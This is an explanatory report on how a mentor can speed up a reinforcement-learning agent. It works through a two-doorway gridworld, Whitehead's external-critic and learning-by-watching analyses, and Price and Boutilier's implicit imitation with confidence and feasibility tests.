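# Explicit teaching in reinforcement learning: how a mentor guides a learner's exploration, and how this differs from passive observation

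## Two ways a mentor can help a learner: teaching it and being watched

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour. The designer has little to specify, since the agent doesn't need a list of correct actions, but learning can be very slow because an agent that knows nothing has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success.

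Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have tried to shorten the search by giving the *learner*, the agent that learns by trial and error, a *mentor*, a second agent that already knows the task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier 2011, dating from 2003) uses "mentor" for any agent from which a learner can learn, even one that helps unwillingly or unknowingly, and this report does the same. A mentor that chooses its actions to help the learner is a *teacher*, and its help is *explicit teaching*. Learning by watching a mentor that is pursuing its own goals is *passive observation*. Both kinds of help change the learner's *exploration*, in which it tries actions and visits places whose value it does not yet know.

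### A learner alone in a small room

Picture a room seven squares wide and five high, with a wall down the middle and two doorways in the wall.

```
E  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  #  .  .  .
```

The learner starts at S and has to reach the goal, G. The # signs are walls, and E is where an expert will start later. Each square the learner can stand on is a *state*. In every state it can take one of four *actions*, stepping up, down, left or right. A step into a wall leaves it where it was. The *reward* is 1 for the step that enters G and 0 for any other step. Reaching G ends the trip, and the next trip begins at S.

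Rewards that come later count for less. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, write the total that the learner tries to maximise as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. The shortest route from S runs through the lower doorway and takes 8 steps, so it is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The best route through the upper doorway takes 12 steps and is worth 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. Without discounting both routes would be worth exactly 1, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the short one.

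A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many learners store a table of *Q-values* instead of the policy itself. Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the learner's policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In this room the table has 124 entries, four for each of the 31 open squares other than the goal.

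Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple way to fill in the table. After each step the learner changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the square the learner left, a the step it took, r the reward it got and s′ the square where it ended up. The maximum runs over the four actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the step's new estimated value (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus its old value in the table. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference the learner adds to the old value.

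Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. At first every bracket comes to 0, so no entry changes until the learner happens to step into G. The entry for that step then rises to 0.5, while the others stay at 0. If the learner takes the same route on its next trip, the entry for the second-to-last step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Value spreads back from the goal one step per trip, so a learner repeating the same eight-step route would need eight trips before its first step out of S had any value. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same effect for a close relative of Q-learning. After one long, winding path to a goal, the one-step method strengthens only the final action, while a ten-step version strengthens the last ten.

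All this assumes that the learner reaches the goal in the first place, which can require exploration. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, can get stuck on the first action that worked. The usual remedy is the *epsilon-greedy* rule, under which the learner takes the highest-valued action most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Sutton and Barto tested the rule on 2,000 random problems, each a choice among ten slot machines with unknown average payouts. The purely greedy method found the best machine in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early payouts from the best machine were low and it never tried that machine again. With ε at 0.1, the learner usually found the best machine but could never play it more than 91% of the time, because it kept choosing at random even after it had nothing left to learn from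 doing so.

Random choices work tolerably well when every action brings an immediate reward, but badly when reward is rare. In the room, a learner with an empty table moves at random, and only nine of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight steps lead from S to G, so its chance of walking a shortest route on the first try is about one in 7,300. The room is small enough that the learner will still reach G before long by wandering. In larger tasks it may not, and Whitehead (1991) showed that the search time of unaided Q-learning can grow exponentially with the depth of the task. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, wrote that success depends on the agent reaching the goal by chance, and that if that chance is arbitrarily small, learning takes arbitrarily long. Q-values are guaranteed to converge to the correct ones, given suitable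 step sizes, so long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state, but the guarantee sets no useful limit on how long that takes.

### Three questions to ask of a mentor

Lin aptly described teaching as external guidance for a search, but the description fits a watched expert nearly as well as a tutor, since both can draw the learner towards the relevant part of the environment. Three questions distinguish the two.

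Explicit teaching differs from passive observation in whether the mentor's behaviour depends on the learner. In passive observation, the mentor would behave the same way if nobody were watching, whereas in explicit teaching, the teacher's choices depend on the effect it expects them to have on the learner. "Passive" here describes the mentor. In an earlier conference paper, *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier used the word for the learner, writing of an agent "passively observing" cooperative teachers. Under the definition used here, a learner may work hard at watching, even changing its own path to keep the mentor in view, and this is still passive observation if the mentor takes no notice.

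To decide whether an animal is teaching, biologists have relied heavily on whether it gives anything up to help, because they cannot ask it what it is trying to do. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, they favour a definition that Caro and Hauser proposed in 1992. Under this definition, a knowledgeable individual teaches if it changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer, the change harms it or at least brings it no immediate benefit, and the observer learns more easily as a result. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports that meerkats, ants and babblers all teach by this standard. Adult meerkats, for instance, give the young dead prey at first and disabled prey later. Many psychologists, by contrast, call it teaching only when a knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour with the intention of helping another to learn.

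Explicit teaching in reinforcement learning is closer to the psychologists' definition, although a program can satisfy it just by calculating how its choices will affect the learner. The definition doesn't require the teacher to sacrifice anything, and a teacher who calls out instructions from a chair may lose almost nothing. But a sacrifice is good evidence of teaching, because it is hard to explain why a mentor would knowingly take a worse route than it could have unless someone else benefits.

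A teacher can comment on what the learner has just done, demonstrate, advise it on what to do next, add rewards, or give a hint about something the learner cannot see. Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the learner's action was but not whether a better one existed, from instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did. In the room, a teacher restricted to comments has to wait for the learner to step towards the lower doorway before approving. A teacher who can give advice can say "go right" even if the learner has never tried that step. The watched expert can do neither, so the learner has to get everything from the expert's movements.

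### The same room, watched and then taught

The expert starts at E, in the top left corner of the room, and tries to reach G for its own reward. Its best route runs along the top row, through the upper doorway and down to G. This route takes 8 steps and is worth 0.48 to the expert.

Suppose the learner, watching from S, knows that G gives a reward and can see where the expert goes. It can then work out that the top left corner is eight steps from the reward without having been there. It moves up four squares, joins the expert's route and reaches G in 12 steps in total. Its policy now has a value of 0.31 from S, a large improvement on moving at random.

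The learner has also missed the shortcut. The expert never goes near the lower doorway, because from E that route takes 10 steps instead of 8, so the learner has seen nothing of it. Epsilon-greedy exploration is unlikely to find it. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, the learner takes each action other than its highest-valued one with probability 0.025. Suppose the highest-valued action is already "up" in the squares between the left-hand column and the lower doorway. To walk straight across, the learner must then take three lower-valued actions in a row. The chance of that is one in 64,000 each time it passes, and it would still have the far half of the room to cross. Other routes to the doorway also need a run of unlikely steps.

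Price and Boutilier recognised this danger in their own method. In theory, a learner that keeps exploring, and reduces its exploration slowly enough, will find the best policy whether or not it watched a mentor. In practice, designers cut exploration quickly to benefit early from what the mentor has shown, and the learner may then settle for a route that works but is not the best. Price and Boutilier defended the method by arguing that if a task is hard enough to call for imitation, there is no reason to expect that the learner would have found something better alone, and a mediocre solution is better than none. That seems right if the learner would otherwise search alone, but the defence is weaker when a mentor knows a better route and is willing to point it out.

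Now suppose the expert cares how the learner does. It notices that the learner climbs to the top row on every trip, so the next time it leaves E, it walks down the left-hand side instead, turns along the second row from the bottom, passes through the lower doorway and goes up to G. This trip takes 10 steps and is worth 0.39 to the expert, down from 0.48. The learner sees the expert use the doorway, which is one row above the learner's own starting square, and from then on it reaches the goal in 8 steps. Its trips are now worth 0.48 instead of 0.31. The expert gives up 0.09 once so that the learner can gain about 0.16 on every later trip.

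Anyone who copied the teacher's walk from E would take two more steps than necessary, and an observer who assumed it was the expert's best route might conclude that something was blocking the upper doorway. The walk was useful because it showed this particular learner something it didn't know. Unlike the indifferent expert, the teacher also needed to see what the learner was doing. If it hadn't seen the learner walking up to the top row, it would have had no reason to take the longer route.

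If the learner starts at E instead, the advantage disappears, because the expert's ordinary route is then exactly the one the learner should take and no detour could improve on it. Price and Boutilier make the same observation about the extreme case in which an expert mentor and a learner face identical tasks. With the original starting square, the detour is worth making only because the learner needs to see a different path from the one that suits the expert.

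### Where Price and Boutilier drew the line

Price and Boutilier surveyed earlier work on explicit teaching, demonstration, the sharing of *privileged information* (facts that the mentor has and the learner cannot observe) and several kinds of imitation. They wrote that the "common thread" was the use of a mentor to guide the learner's exploration, typically through some form of explicit communication. They contrasted this with a mentor that makes no effort to instruct. They cited the work of Lin and of Whitehead as models of explicit teaching, whereas Price and Boutilier did not assume that the mentor had any incentive to move in a way that would guide the learner's exploration.

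Their reasons were practical. Agents built by different developers may lack a shared communication protocol, competitors have reason to keep their skills to themselves, and a mentor often has nothing to gain by helping. A learner that can learn by watching doesn't need anyone to teach it, and it can watch several mentors at once. Their algorithm, implicit imitation, uses the mentor's observed movements to improve the learner's estimates of the value of its actions.

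They distinguished explicit teaching from implicit imitation by the mentor's effort and incentive, which is close to asking whether the mentor's behaviour depends on the learner. Implicit imitation also guides exploration. They described it as fundamentally a matter of biasing the learner's exploration, and the learner that climbs to the top row to follow the expert is certainly exploring under guidance.

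A mentor can take account of an onlooker without trying to help it. In discussing extensions of their model, Price and Boutilier note that an agent in a competitive setting may want to disguise its intentions, while a teacher may want to choose actions whose purpose is obvious. An expert that used the upper doorway only when the learner was out of sight would be responding to the learner, but it would be neither teaching nor open to passive observation in the sense defined above.

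Recorded demonstrations are common but harder to classify. Lin had a teacher show how to carry out one instance of a task from some starting point, and recorded the actions, states and rewards in what he called a taught lesson, which the learner replayed many times. An expert might make a set of such recordings once, for learners it will never meet. Under Caro and Hauser's wording, this would not be teaching, since no naive observer is present. Under the definition by expected effect, it would be, provided that the expert chose what to record with some future learner in mind. A log of the expert's ordinary work would count as passive observation, even if it matched the recordings step for step.

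The recordings alone may therefore not show whether the expert is teaching or only being watched. To tell, one has to know what the expert would have done if it expected no learner. An expert that records for strangers is also limited as a teacher. It can walk through both doorways in case somebody needs to see them, but it cannot find out which one a particular learner has missed.

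## A critic who judges each action, and how much search it saves

A critic watches one learner and comments on its actions, so it can respond to that learner's mistakes, unlike an expert recording for strangers. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much search such a critic saves and how much a learner saves by only watching others. Both calculations use the same kind of learner in the same simplified world, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between a teacher and a mentor who ignores the learner.

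### Why an unaided learner wanders

Whitehead's learner uses Q-learning, and all its Q-values start at zero. Its world is deterministic, so an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and reversible, so after any move some action leads straight back. Only entering the goal brings a reward. The room with two doorways satisfies all of this, but Whitehead also requires something it doesn't satisfy, that every state have the same number of actions leading towards the goal, the same number leading away and the same number leaving the distance unchanged. The only exception is the outer edge, where actions that would lead further away leave the distance unchanged.

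The learner moves at random until it first reaches the goal, because its table is still empty. The mix of good and bad actions is the same everywhere, so only the learner's distance from the goal matters, and the search becomes a random walk along a line.

Imagine a corridor with the goal at one end and a panel of 20 unlabelled buttons. Nine of them move the learner one square towards the goal and eleven move it one square away. The chance of stepping away, P+, is 0.55, and the chance of stepping closer, P−, is 0.45. Let k be the greatest possible distance from the goal, i the distance at which the learner starts, and d_j the average number of steps it takes to get from distance j to distance j − 1. At the far end the learner can only wait for a good button to come up:

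d_k = 1 / P−

Anywhere nearer, it spends one step, and with probability P+ that step takes it one square further out. It then has to get back to where it was and try again. So d_j = 1 + P+ · (d_(j+1) + d_j), which rearranges to

d_j = (1 + P+ · d_(j+1)) / P−

The average time to reach the goal is d_1 + d_2 + … + d_i. For k = 40, the calculation starts with d_40 = 2.2, d_39 = 4.9 and d_38 = 8.3, and ends with d_1 at about 30,600. Even a learner right beside the goal would need about 30,600 steps on average, because it may well step away, and coming back from the far part of the corridor takes a very long time.

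Adding up the terms for a learner that starts ten squares from the goal gives the following averages.

| Greatest distance k | P+ = 0.45 | P+ = 0.50 | P+ = 0.51 | P+ = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 95 | 310 | 436 | 2,534 |
| 40 | 100 | 710 | 1,583 | about 146,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,910 | about 22,500 | about 25 billion |

The goal is ten squares away in every row. Only the amount of empty corridor behind the learner changes. When P+ is below one half the extra corridor hardly matters, and at exactly one half the time grows in proportion to k. Above one half it grows exponentially. With r = P+/P−, Whitehead's general formula, for any P+ other than one half, is

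1/(1 − P=) · [ P+/(P+ − P−)² · r^(k−i) · (r^i − 1) − i/(P+ − P−) ]

where P= is the chance of a move that leaves the distance unchanged. Such moves only stretch the walk: if they make up a quarter of the total, every figure in the table rises by a third.

Whitehead expected P+ to exceed one half in many interesting problems. A robot assembling an engine at random will mostly do something useless or harmful, and a child combining blocks at random will take a long time to build any particular object. Random search is much easier on an open grid, where from most squares two of the four steps lead toward the goal and two lead away.

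These averages also understate how much a learner must search on its own, because they cover only the search before it first reaches the goal, and it knows little more when it begins its second search.

### How the critic's verdicts enter the learner's choices

Whitehead called the teaching method Learning with an External Critic (LEC) and analysed a version with two possible verdicts, called Biasing Binary LEC (BB-LEC). After each of the learner's steps, the critic responds with probability P_critic. It gives +R if the action was optimal and −R if it was not, where R is a fixed positive number. No response counts as 0.

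The learner keeps these verdicts in a separate table, B, and continues to learn its Q-values from the environment's reward alone. After taking action a in state s, it changes one entry of B:

B(s, a) ← (1 − ψ) · B(s, a) + ψ · verdict

Here ψ (psi) is a number between 0 and 1. The learner chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B(s, a). The weighting by ψ lets old verdicts fade if the critic stops repeating them. Whitehead included this because the task might change, and a learner that kept every verdict at full strength would have trouble adapting.

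In the room, the learner that watched the expert had settled on the longer route through the upper doorway. Suppose it is one square above its starting point, in the row of the lower doorway. Its Q-value for stepping up again is about 0.35, and it has never tried another action there. When it steps up, a critic with R = 1 objects, and with ψ at 0.5 the bias for that step becomes −0.5. The total is now −0.15, so on its next trip the learner prefers one of the three untried actions. The critic also objects to stepping left into the wall and stepping back down, but approves of stepping right, the only remaining action. The learner has to repeat a similar process on the next few squares, but it will find the lower doorway, even though the critic has never been near that doorway and has never told it which action to take.

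### Late verdicts, and two ways of making use of them

With a critic, Whitehead showed, the expected time to learn the actions along an optimal path is at most

k · |S| · b / P_critic

where |S| is the number of states and b the number of actions in each. One way to see why is to count the pairs of state and action, of which there are |S| · b. The learner has to try each pair 1/P_critic times on average before the critic says anything about it. Between two of these uninformed tries it may pass through states where it already knows the right move, but only about k in a row, since each such move takes it one step closer to the goal.

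For a given depth, this limit grows linearly with the number of states. In the corridor with k = 40 and a critic who always speaks, it is 40 × 41 × 20, or 32,800 steps, compared with an average of 146,000 for the random walk. With k = 100, it is 202,000 steps, compared with 25 billion. If the critic speaks only one time in ten, the limit for the shorter corridor rises to 328,000, which is worse than the average for random search. Whitehead called the bound weak, and it does allow for a learner that tries every button on every square. But an inattentive critic only multiplies the limit by a constant, so in a deep enough space even a critic who rarely speaks makes the search much faster than random search. In simulations with Ballard, Whitehead found that infrequent feedback still improved performance substantially, and that the method tolerated noisy and missing verdicts.

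The size of the state space matters because the critic judges an action only after the learner has taken it. If the learner wrongly steps up, it is already one square higher when it receives the feedback, which doesn't help it choose its next action. The feedback will help when the learner returns to the square below, but in a large space that may take a long time, and meanwhile the learner has to gather new feedback wherever it is.

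Suppose, then, that the learner can take back a move as soon as the critic objects. It stays where it is until it hits on a good action. Each bad try costs two steps, one out and one back, and the good one costs a single step. If p is the chance that a random action leads closer to the goal, the learner needs 1/p tries on average, so the whole path takes at most

(2/p − 1) · i

steps, where p = P−(1 − P=) in Whitehead's notation. From ten squares out in the corridor, with p at 0.45, that is about 34 steps, whether the corridor has 40 squares or a million. P_critic has dropped out of the formula, which fits a critic who comments on every move. The learner also needs what Whitehead called an inverse model, which tells it how to reverse each action. A learner that starts out knowing nothing about its buttons would have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

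A learner that cannot reverse its moves may still be able to start again. Whitehead considered one that gives up on each trip after n steps, where n is at least the solution length i. On each trip it follows the moves already approved and then guesses. With probability p the guess is right and extends the known path by one step, so the learner needs about i/p trips, or n · i/p steps. If the learner in the corridor gives up after 20 steps, this comes to 444 steps in total. Whitehead described the result as linear in i, which is true for a fixed n. But n must grow as solutions get longer, so the time grows at least as fast as the square of the solution length. The time still doesn't depend on the size of the space. Whitehead derived a similar result for a learner that starts again as soon as the critic objects.

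A learner that generalises, for instance with a neural network, may not need to go back to a state to use the critic's feedback on it. If the same action is usually right in neighbouring states, the learner can apply feedback about the last square to its current one. Whitehead suspected that this would be the real source of the method's power, though the theorems do not cover it.

### Watching beginners and watching an expert

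In Whitehead's other method, Learning By Watching, the learner sees every state, action and reward of the agents around it and updates its Q-values as if the experience were its own. No critic judges the actions. Whitehead admitted this was overly simple. Later methods, including Price and Boutilier's, do not require the learner to see the mentor's actions.

The agents a learner watches can be as ignorant as the learner itself. If n beginners search at once and all watch each other, the others learn from the first to reach the goal, and Whitehead showed that the expected learning time falls towards its minimum at a rate proportional to 1/n. In the corridor with k = 40, a single beginner starting ten squares from the goal has about a 13% chance of reaching it before drifting to the far end. With ten beginners, the chance that at least one reaches the goal is about 76%. Otherwise, all ten drift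 to the far end, and each takes exponentially long to get back. This is why, as Whitehead noted, a population of beginners may still need time that is exponential in the depth of the space.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan tried something similar with simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid. Whenever one of two hunters caught the prey, it sent the other a complete record of the chase, which the other replayed to update its own Q-values. The pair learned faster than two hunters who shared nothing, and faster still when the records came from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. All the hunters eventually reached the same level of performance. Tan's prey moved at random, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on Whitehead's assumption of a deterministic world.

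Watching an expert also changes Whitehead's calculation. If a skilled role model and a beginner work on identical tasks side by side, and the beginner starts again whenever it goes too long without success, its learning time no longer depends on the size of the space. Value spreads back only one square per trip, so watching ten trips along a ten-step path would give every correct action on it a positive value. After these 100 steps, the beginner could walk to the goal itself. This count grows with the square of the path length, whereas Whitehead's summary says the time grows linearly, but neither depends on k.

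The learner has to start again because it can wander into states the expert never visits, where watching the expert teaches it nothing. But a critic can judge the learner's actions in any state.

### What the mentor has to know, and what happens if it is wrong

The role model needs to know only one good route and can be unaware that anyone is watching. The critic has to follow this particular learner and recognise the best action in any state the learner may stray into, even one far from any sensible route. The critic also has to interpret and judge what the learner did, which leaves the learner only numbers to add up. A learner that watches a role model has to work out the role model's state, actions and rewards for itself.

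Watching a role model for 100 steps can replace a random search of 146,000 steps, and the expert does nothing extra. But this result assumes that the expert and learner have identical tasks, and an expert pursuing its own goals has no reason to arrange that. In the room, the expert started from a different corner and never used the lower doorway. The critic has to do more work than the role model, but it can help without having a task of its own near the learner.

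Whitehead's critic is a rudimentary teacher. It applies a fixed rule and does not predict how its judgements will affect the learner. But Price and Boutilier were right to count this work as explicit teaching, because the critic's feedback serves only to improve the learner's behaviour, and without a learner the critic would have nothing to judge.

A bad critic does harm in a way that a clumsy peer does not. When the learner watches a peer make a mistake, it still records correctly which state the action led to and that it earned no reward. When a critic misjudges an action, the learner acts on that false judgment. Before the first reward, all the Q-values are zero, so only the bias from the critic's feedback determines what the learner does.

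Whitehead kept trial and error so that the learner could use a critic without depending on it completely. Extending the critic's two verdicts to a list of recommended actions would bring learning close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program copies correct answers. BB-LEC only partly limits this dependence, because a verdict fades only when the learner repeats the action. If the critic praises a bad action and then gives no more feedback, the learner keeps taking that action. With ψ at 0.5, the bias halves each time, so a bias of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.016 after five repetitions and the Q-values take over. If the critic wrongly condemns a good action, the learner avoids it and the bias doesn't fade. The learner then returns to the action only through an exploratory step or after every alternative fails. Repeated blame can drive the bias close to −1, enough to outweigh the true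 value of the first step along the lower doorway's row in the room, which is only 0.53.

### How much depends on the idealised world

Whitehead expected the results to carry over to less regular spaces and to other algorithms that begin with a blind search, but the critic's advantage over the random walk is less robust than that suggests. In the corridor, eleven buttons lead away and nine lead back, so several outward moves share a return. Suppose every move had its own reverse. The number of moves from one ring of states (all those at the same distance from the goal) to the next ring out would then equal the number leading back, and each ring would have P+/P− times as many states as the ring inside it. With P+ above one half, the number of states would grow exponentially with depth, about as fast as the random walk's search time, so a limit proportional to the number of states would be no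 improvement. The results for undoing moves and starting again would still hold, since they don't depend on the number of states.

A more damaging objection is that an unaided learner can avoid exponential search if the designer makes a small change to the rewards or the starting values, as Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If every action earns a reward of −1, for example, the value of an action drops below zero once the learner has tried it. Untried actions, still at zero, look better, so even a greedy learner keeps trying new things. With n states and no duplicate actions, it reaches the goal in a number of steps that grows no faster than n³. *Exploration with and without a Map*, also by Koenig and Simmons, describes a space where any learner without prior knowledge can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no method can improve on this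 worst case by more than a constant factor. For 101 states that is 171,700 steps. The random walk takes 25 billion steps on average in the corridor with k = 100, which also has 101 states but a different layout.

The exponential cost arises because the learner can't tell what it has already tried from what it hasn't, and a learner can overcome that without a mentor. *Certainty Equivalent Methods*, part of a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates this with an environment from Whitehead. There, a learner that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs far fewer steps than one that moves at random. Whitehead had considered giving the learner an internal model of its world but argued that the model would be useless on the crucial first trial, before it was accurate. Koenig and Simmons found that a partial map can help even then, because it shows the learner the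 shortest way back to something it hasn't tried. In one family of spaces, mapping reduced the worst case from the order of n³ steps to n².

Random search also works better in practice than the corridor suggests. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) reports that a learner can solve many environments by estimating the value of each action under random behaviour and then looking at most a few steps ahead. Liu and Brunskill (2018) identified conditions under which random exploration is provably efficient, but they pointed to tasks resembling a combination lock, where a greedy learner keeps undoing its own progress. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a diving task in which an agent that chooses at random between two actions has almost no chance of reaching the treasure.

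A critic helps most when there are too many states for even a careful explorer to visit. A maze that forks fifty times, left or right, has roughly one quadrillion ends. If only one end holds a prize, a learner that never tries the same end twice would still have to visit about half of them on average. With a critic judging each step and the ability to step back, the learner makes at most one mistake per fork and reaches the prize within 150 steps. An expert heading for the same prize would unintentionally show the learner the whole route in fifty steps. But if the expert wants a different prize and leaves the learner's route at the second fork, the learner finds out only which way to go at the first.

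## What a learner can gain by watching alone

A mentor with a different goal still shows a learner which states an agent can reach from others. Price and Boutilier built implicit imitation on this idea. Their learner uses the mentor's movements to improve its own model of the environment, then uses that model to work out what is best for itself instead of copying the mentor.

The learner sees less than Whitehead's watcher did. It sees which state the mentor is in at each moment, but not the mentor's actions or rewards. It knows its own reward in every state, even those it has never visited, but has to learn where its actions lead. Price and Boutilier also assume that the two agents move through the same states without interfering with each other, though the agents can have different goals. They initially assume that, for each of the mentor's actions, the learner has one with the same effect.

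### Adding the mentor's move to the learner's options

The learner keeps two sets of estimates. From its own steps it estimates Pr_o(s, a, t), the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. From watching, it estimates Pr_m(s, t), the probability that the mentor goes from s to t, whatever action the mentor is using. It then computes the value of each state as

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max { max over a of Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) · V(t), Σ Pr_m(s, t) · V(t) }

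where R(s) is the learner's own reward for being in s and each sum runs over all states t. Without the last sum this is the Bellman equation, the standard rule for computing values when one knows where actions lead. The last sum adds one more option, "do whatever the mentor does here", and Price and Boutilier call the result the augmented Bellman equation.

Take the room with two doorways again, and the square directly above G, which the learner has never visited. Rewards now belong to states instead of steps, so G itself has a value of 1 and every other value comes out lower than before by a factor of 0.9. The learner starts out believing that any action might take it to any of the five adjoining squares, diagonals included, or leave it where it is. Each of its four actions therefore has a one-in-six chance of reaching G, and every other square still has a value of 0. Now it sees the expert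 step from this square into G. If it takes that one sighting at face value, Pr_m is 1, and the update is

V = 0 + 0.9 × max { 1/6, 1 } = 0.9

The top right corner, where the mentor stood one step earlier, gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The value is multiplied by 0.9 again for each step back along the top row, which gives 0.43 at E. Without the mentor, the result would have been 0.15.

The learner makes these updates without moving. Whenever it sees the mentor leave a state, it updates that state's value, then uses a technique called prioritized sweeping to update a fixed number of other states whose values are likely to change most. After a single observed trip, eight updates can bring value from G back to E, whereas the Q-learner needed eight trips of its own to do the same for a route of that length.

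The extra option makes no difference in the long run, because the mentor's unknown action is one of the learner's own. Once the learner knows what its actions do, the mentor's option can't be better than the best of them. The option matters early on, because the learner has to spread its experience over every action while the mentor keeps repeating one.

The learner now knows that the top row is worth visiting, but not which of its actions will move it along that row. When the mentor's action looks best, the learner picks whichever of its own actions seems to have the most similar results. Early in training this is often a poor guess, and the learner still has to find out what its actions do by trying them.

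Price and Boutilier tested the method in a maze of 25 by 25 squares, with 286 obstacles and a best route of 133 steps. The learner with a mentor had reliable values after about 20,000 steps. An otherwise identical learner without one took about 200,000 and had not reached the goal in the first 20,000. In another maze, the mentor had a different start and goal from the learner, but its route included a shortcut that was useful to both. The squares beside the shortcut sent any learner that strayed onto them back to the start. Learners with and without the mentor both settled on a long detour at first, but the one with the mentor later found the shortcut and almost doubled the rate at which it reached the goal. This mentor used the useful shortcut by chance, just as the expert in the room avoided one by chance, since neither chose its route to help the learner.

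### When the learner should doubt the mentor

In states the mentor rarely visits, Pr_m is mostly guesswork, and the learner can't improve it because it can't send the mentor there. So before using the mentor's option it runs a confidence test. It subtracts from each estimate a penalty proportional to its uncertainty:

V_o⁻ = V_o − c · σ_o and V_m⁻ = V_m − c · σ_m

The learner compares V_o, the value of its best action by its own estimates, with V_m, the value of the mentor's option. Each estimate has a standard deviation σ, and the learner uses whichever option has the higher lower bound, V − cσ. Suppose V_o is 0.40 with a σ of 0.02, V_m is 0.60 with a σ of 0.15, and c is 5. The lower bounds are 0.30 and −0.15, so the learner ignores the mentor and records 0.40.

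Price and Boutilier showed what this prevents by enclosing four squares, each worth 5, behind obstacles. No agent could enter them, but the learner's starting beliefs allowed for diagonal moves, and the mentor never went near enough to prove those beliefs wrong. With c at 0, the learner consistently got stuck beside the squares, but with c at 5 it consistently escaped and did only slightly worse than a learner with no mentor.

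A confidence test doesn't help when the mentor can do things that the learner can't. A learner that has watched the mentor cross a gap many times may correctly predict where the mentor ends up, but if it can't cross the gap itself, it will overvalue the near side and keep going back there. A feasibility test addresses this by comparing the mentor's observed results in a state with the results of each of the learner's own actions. If every action's results differ from the mentor's by more than chance would explain, the learner drops the mentor's option in that state. Until it has enough data, the learner assumes that it can do what the mentor does. This assumption tends to correct itself, because the learner returns to states it overvalues and collects the missing data there.

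Price and Boutilier paired a mentor that moved north, south, east and west with learners that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. The learner with the feasibility test found the best route fastest. The one without it kept trying to go east and did worse in the long run than a learner with no mentor.

But dropping the mentor's option can make the learner abandon a long route because of one step it can't make. The value of everything beyond that step no longer propagates back, so the learner stops pursuing the whole route. In *k-step repair*, the learner first checks whether it already knows a way of at most k steps around the gap and back onto the mentor's path. If not, it keeps the mentor's option for the time being and explores nearby with short random walks, giving up after a set number of attempts. Price and Boutilier tested this with a river three squares wide that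 carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. The mentor crossed it by moving east, which the learner couldn't do. Without repair, the learner judged the crossing impossible and avoided the river. With repair (k = 3), it wandered in the river, taking penalties, until it found its own way across, and then quickly learned the best route. A learner with no mentor found the goal in one of ten runs.

All of this work relied on tables and small grids. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the method for neural networks. Their learner has recordings of an expert's states, infers the missing actions from its own exploration, and switches between following the expert and following its own policy, depending on which seems to be doing better. In the best case it earned 130% more reward per episode than a standard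 deep Q-learner, and it could outperform a mediocre expert. A second version finds other routes around steps that the learner can't reproduce, and learned up to 64% faster than the methods they compared it with. Unlike Price and Boutilier, they assume that the expert and learner share a goal.

### The parts of the task that stay dark

Price and Boutilier divide the states that matter for a task into three regions. In the *explored* region, the learner knows from experience what its actions do. In the *augmented* region, it lacks that experience but has better value estimates from watching the mentor. The *blind* region is everything else. In the room, the learner's own corner is explored, the top row and the right-hand side down to G are augmented, and the lower doorway is blind.

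A learner does best when the first two regions touch. Value from the mentor's path then spreads through the squares the learner already knows, so the learner can go straight to the edge of that region and experiment there. Inside the augmented region, it knows which squares are good but not how to move between them, and a wrong step can land it in the blind region. It can step back if moves are reversible, but otherwise it may have to wait for the next trip.

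The blind region also explains why a learner may settle for the mentor's route when a better one exists. Price and Boutilier start every value at the bottom of the possible range so that the mentor's path stands out. This works, but it also makes every place that neither agent has visited look worthless. Koenig and Simmons had helped the unaided learner by doing the opposite, making untried actions look better than tried ones. With low starting values, only random exploration can take the learner off the mentor's path, and designers usually end that exploration early. Price and Boutilier suggest that the decision is more about how much to explore beyond what reconstructing the mentor's policy requires than about whether to follow a mentor.

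How much exploration that is depends on how the two agents' interests differ. Price and Boutilier call a state *disputed* if the best action there is not the same for mentor and learner. *Fracture*, Φ, is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

Φ = (1 / number of disputed states) × Σ over disputed s of (steps from s to the nearest undisputed state)

If five disputed squares are scattered singly among undisputed ones, the fracture is 1. If the five are in a row with undisputed squares at both ends, their distances to the nearest undisputed square are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which average to a fracture of 1.8. A row of eleven gives about 3.3. The learner has to go further without useful guidance when the stretch of disagreement is longer.

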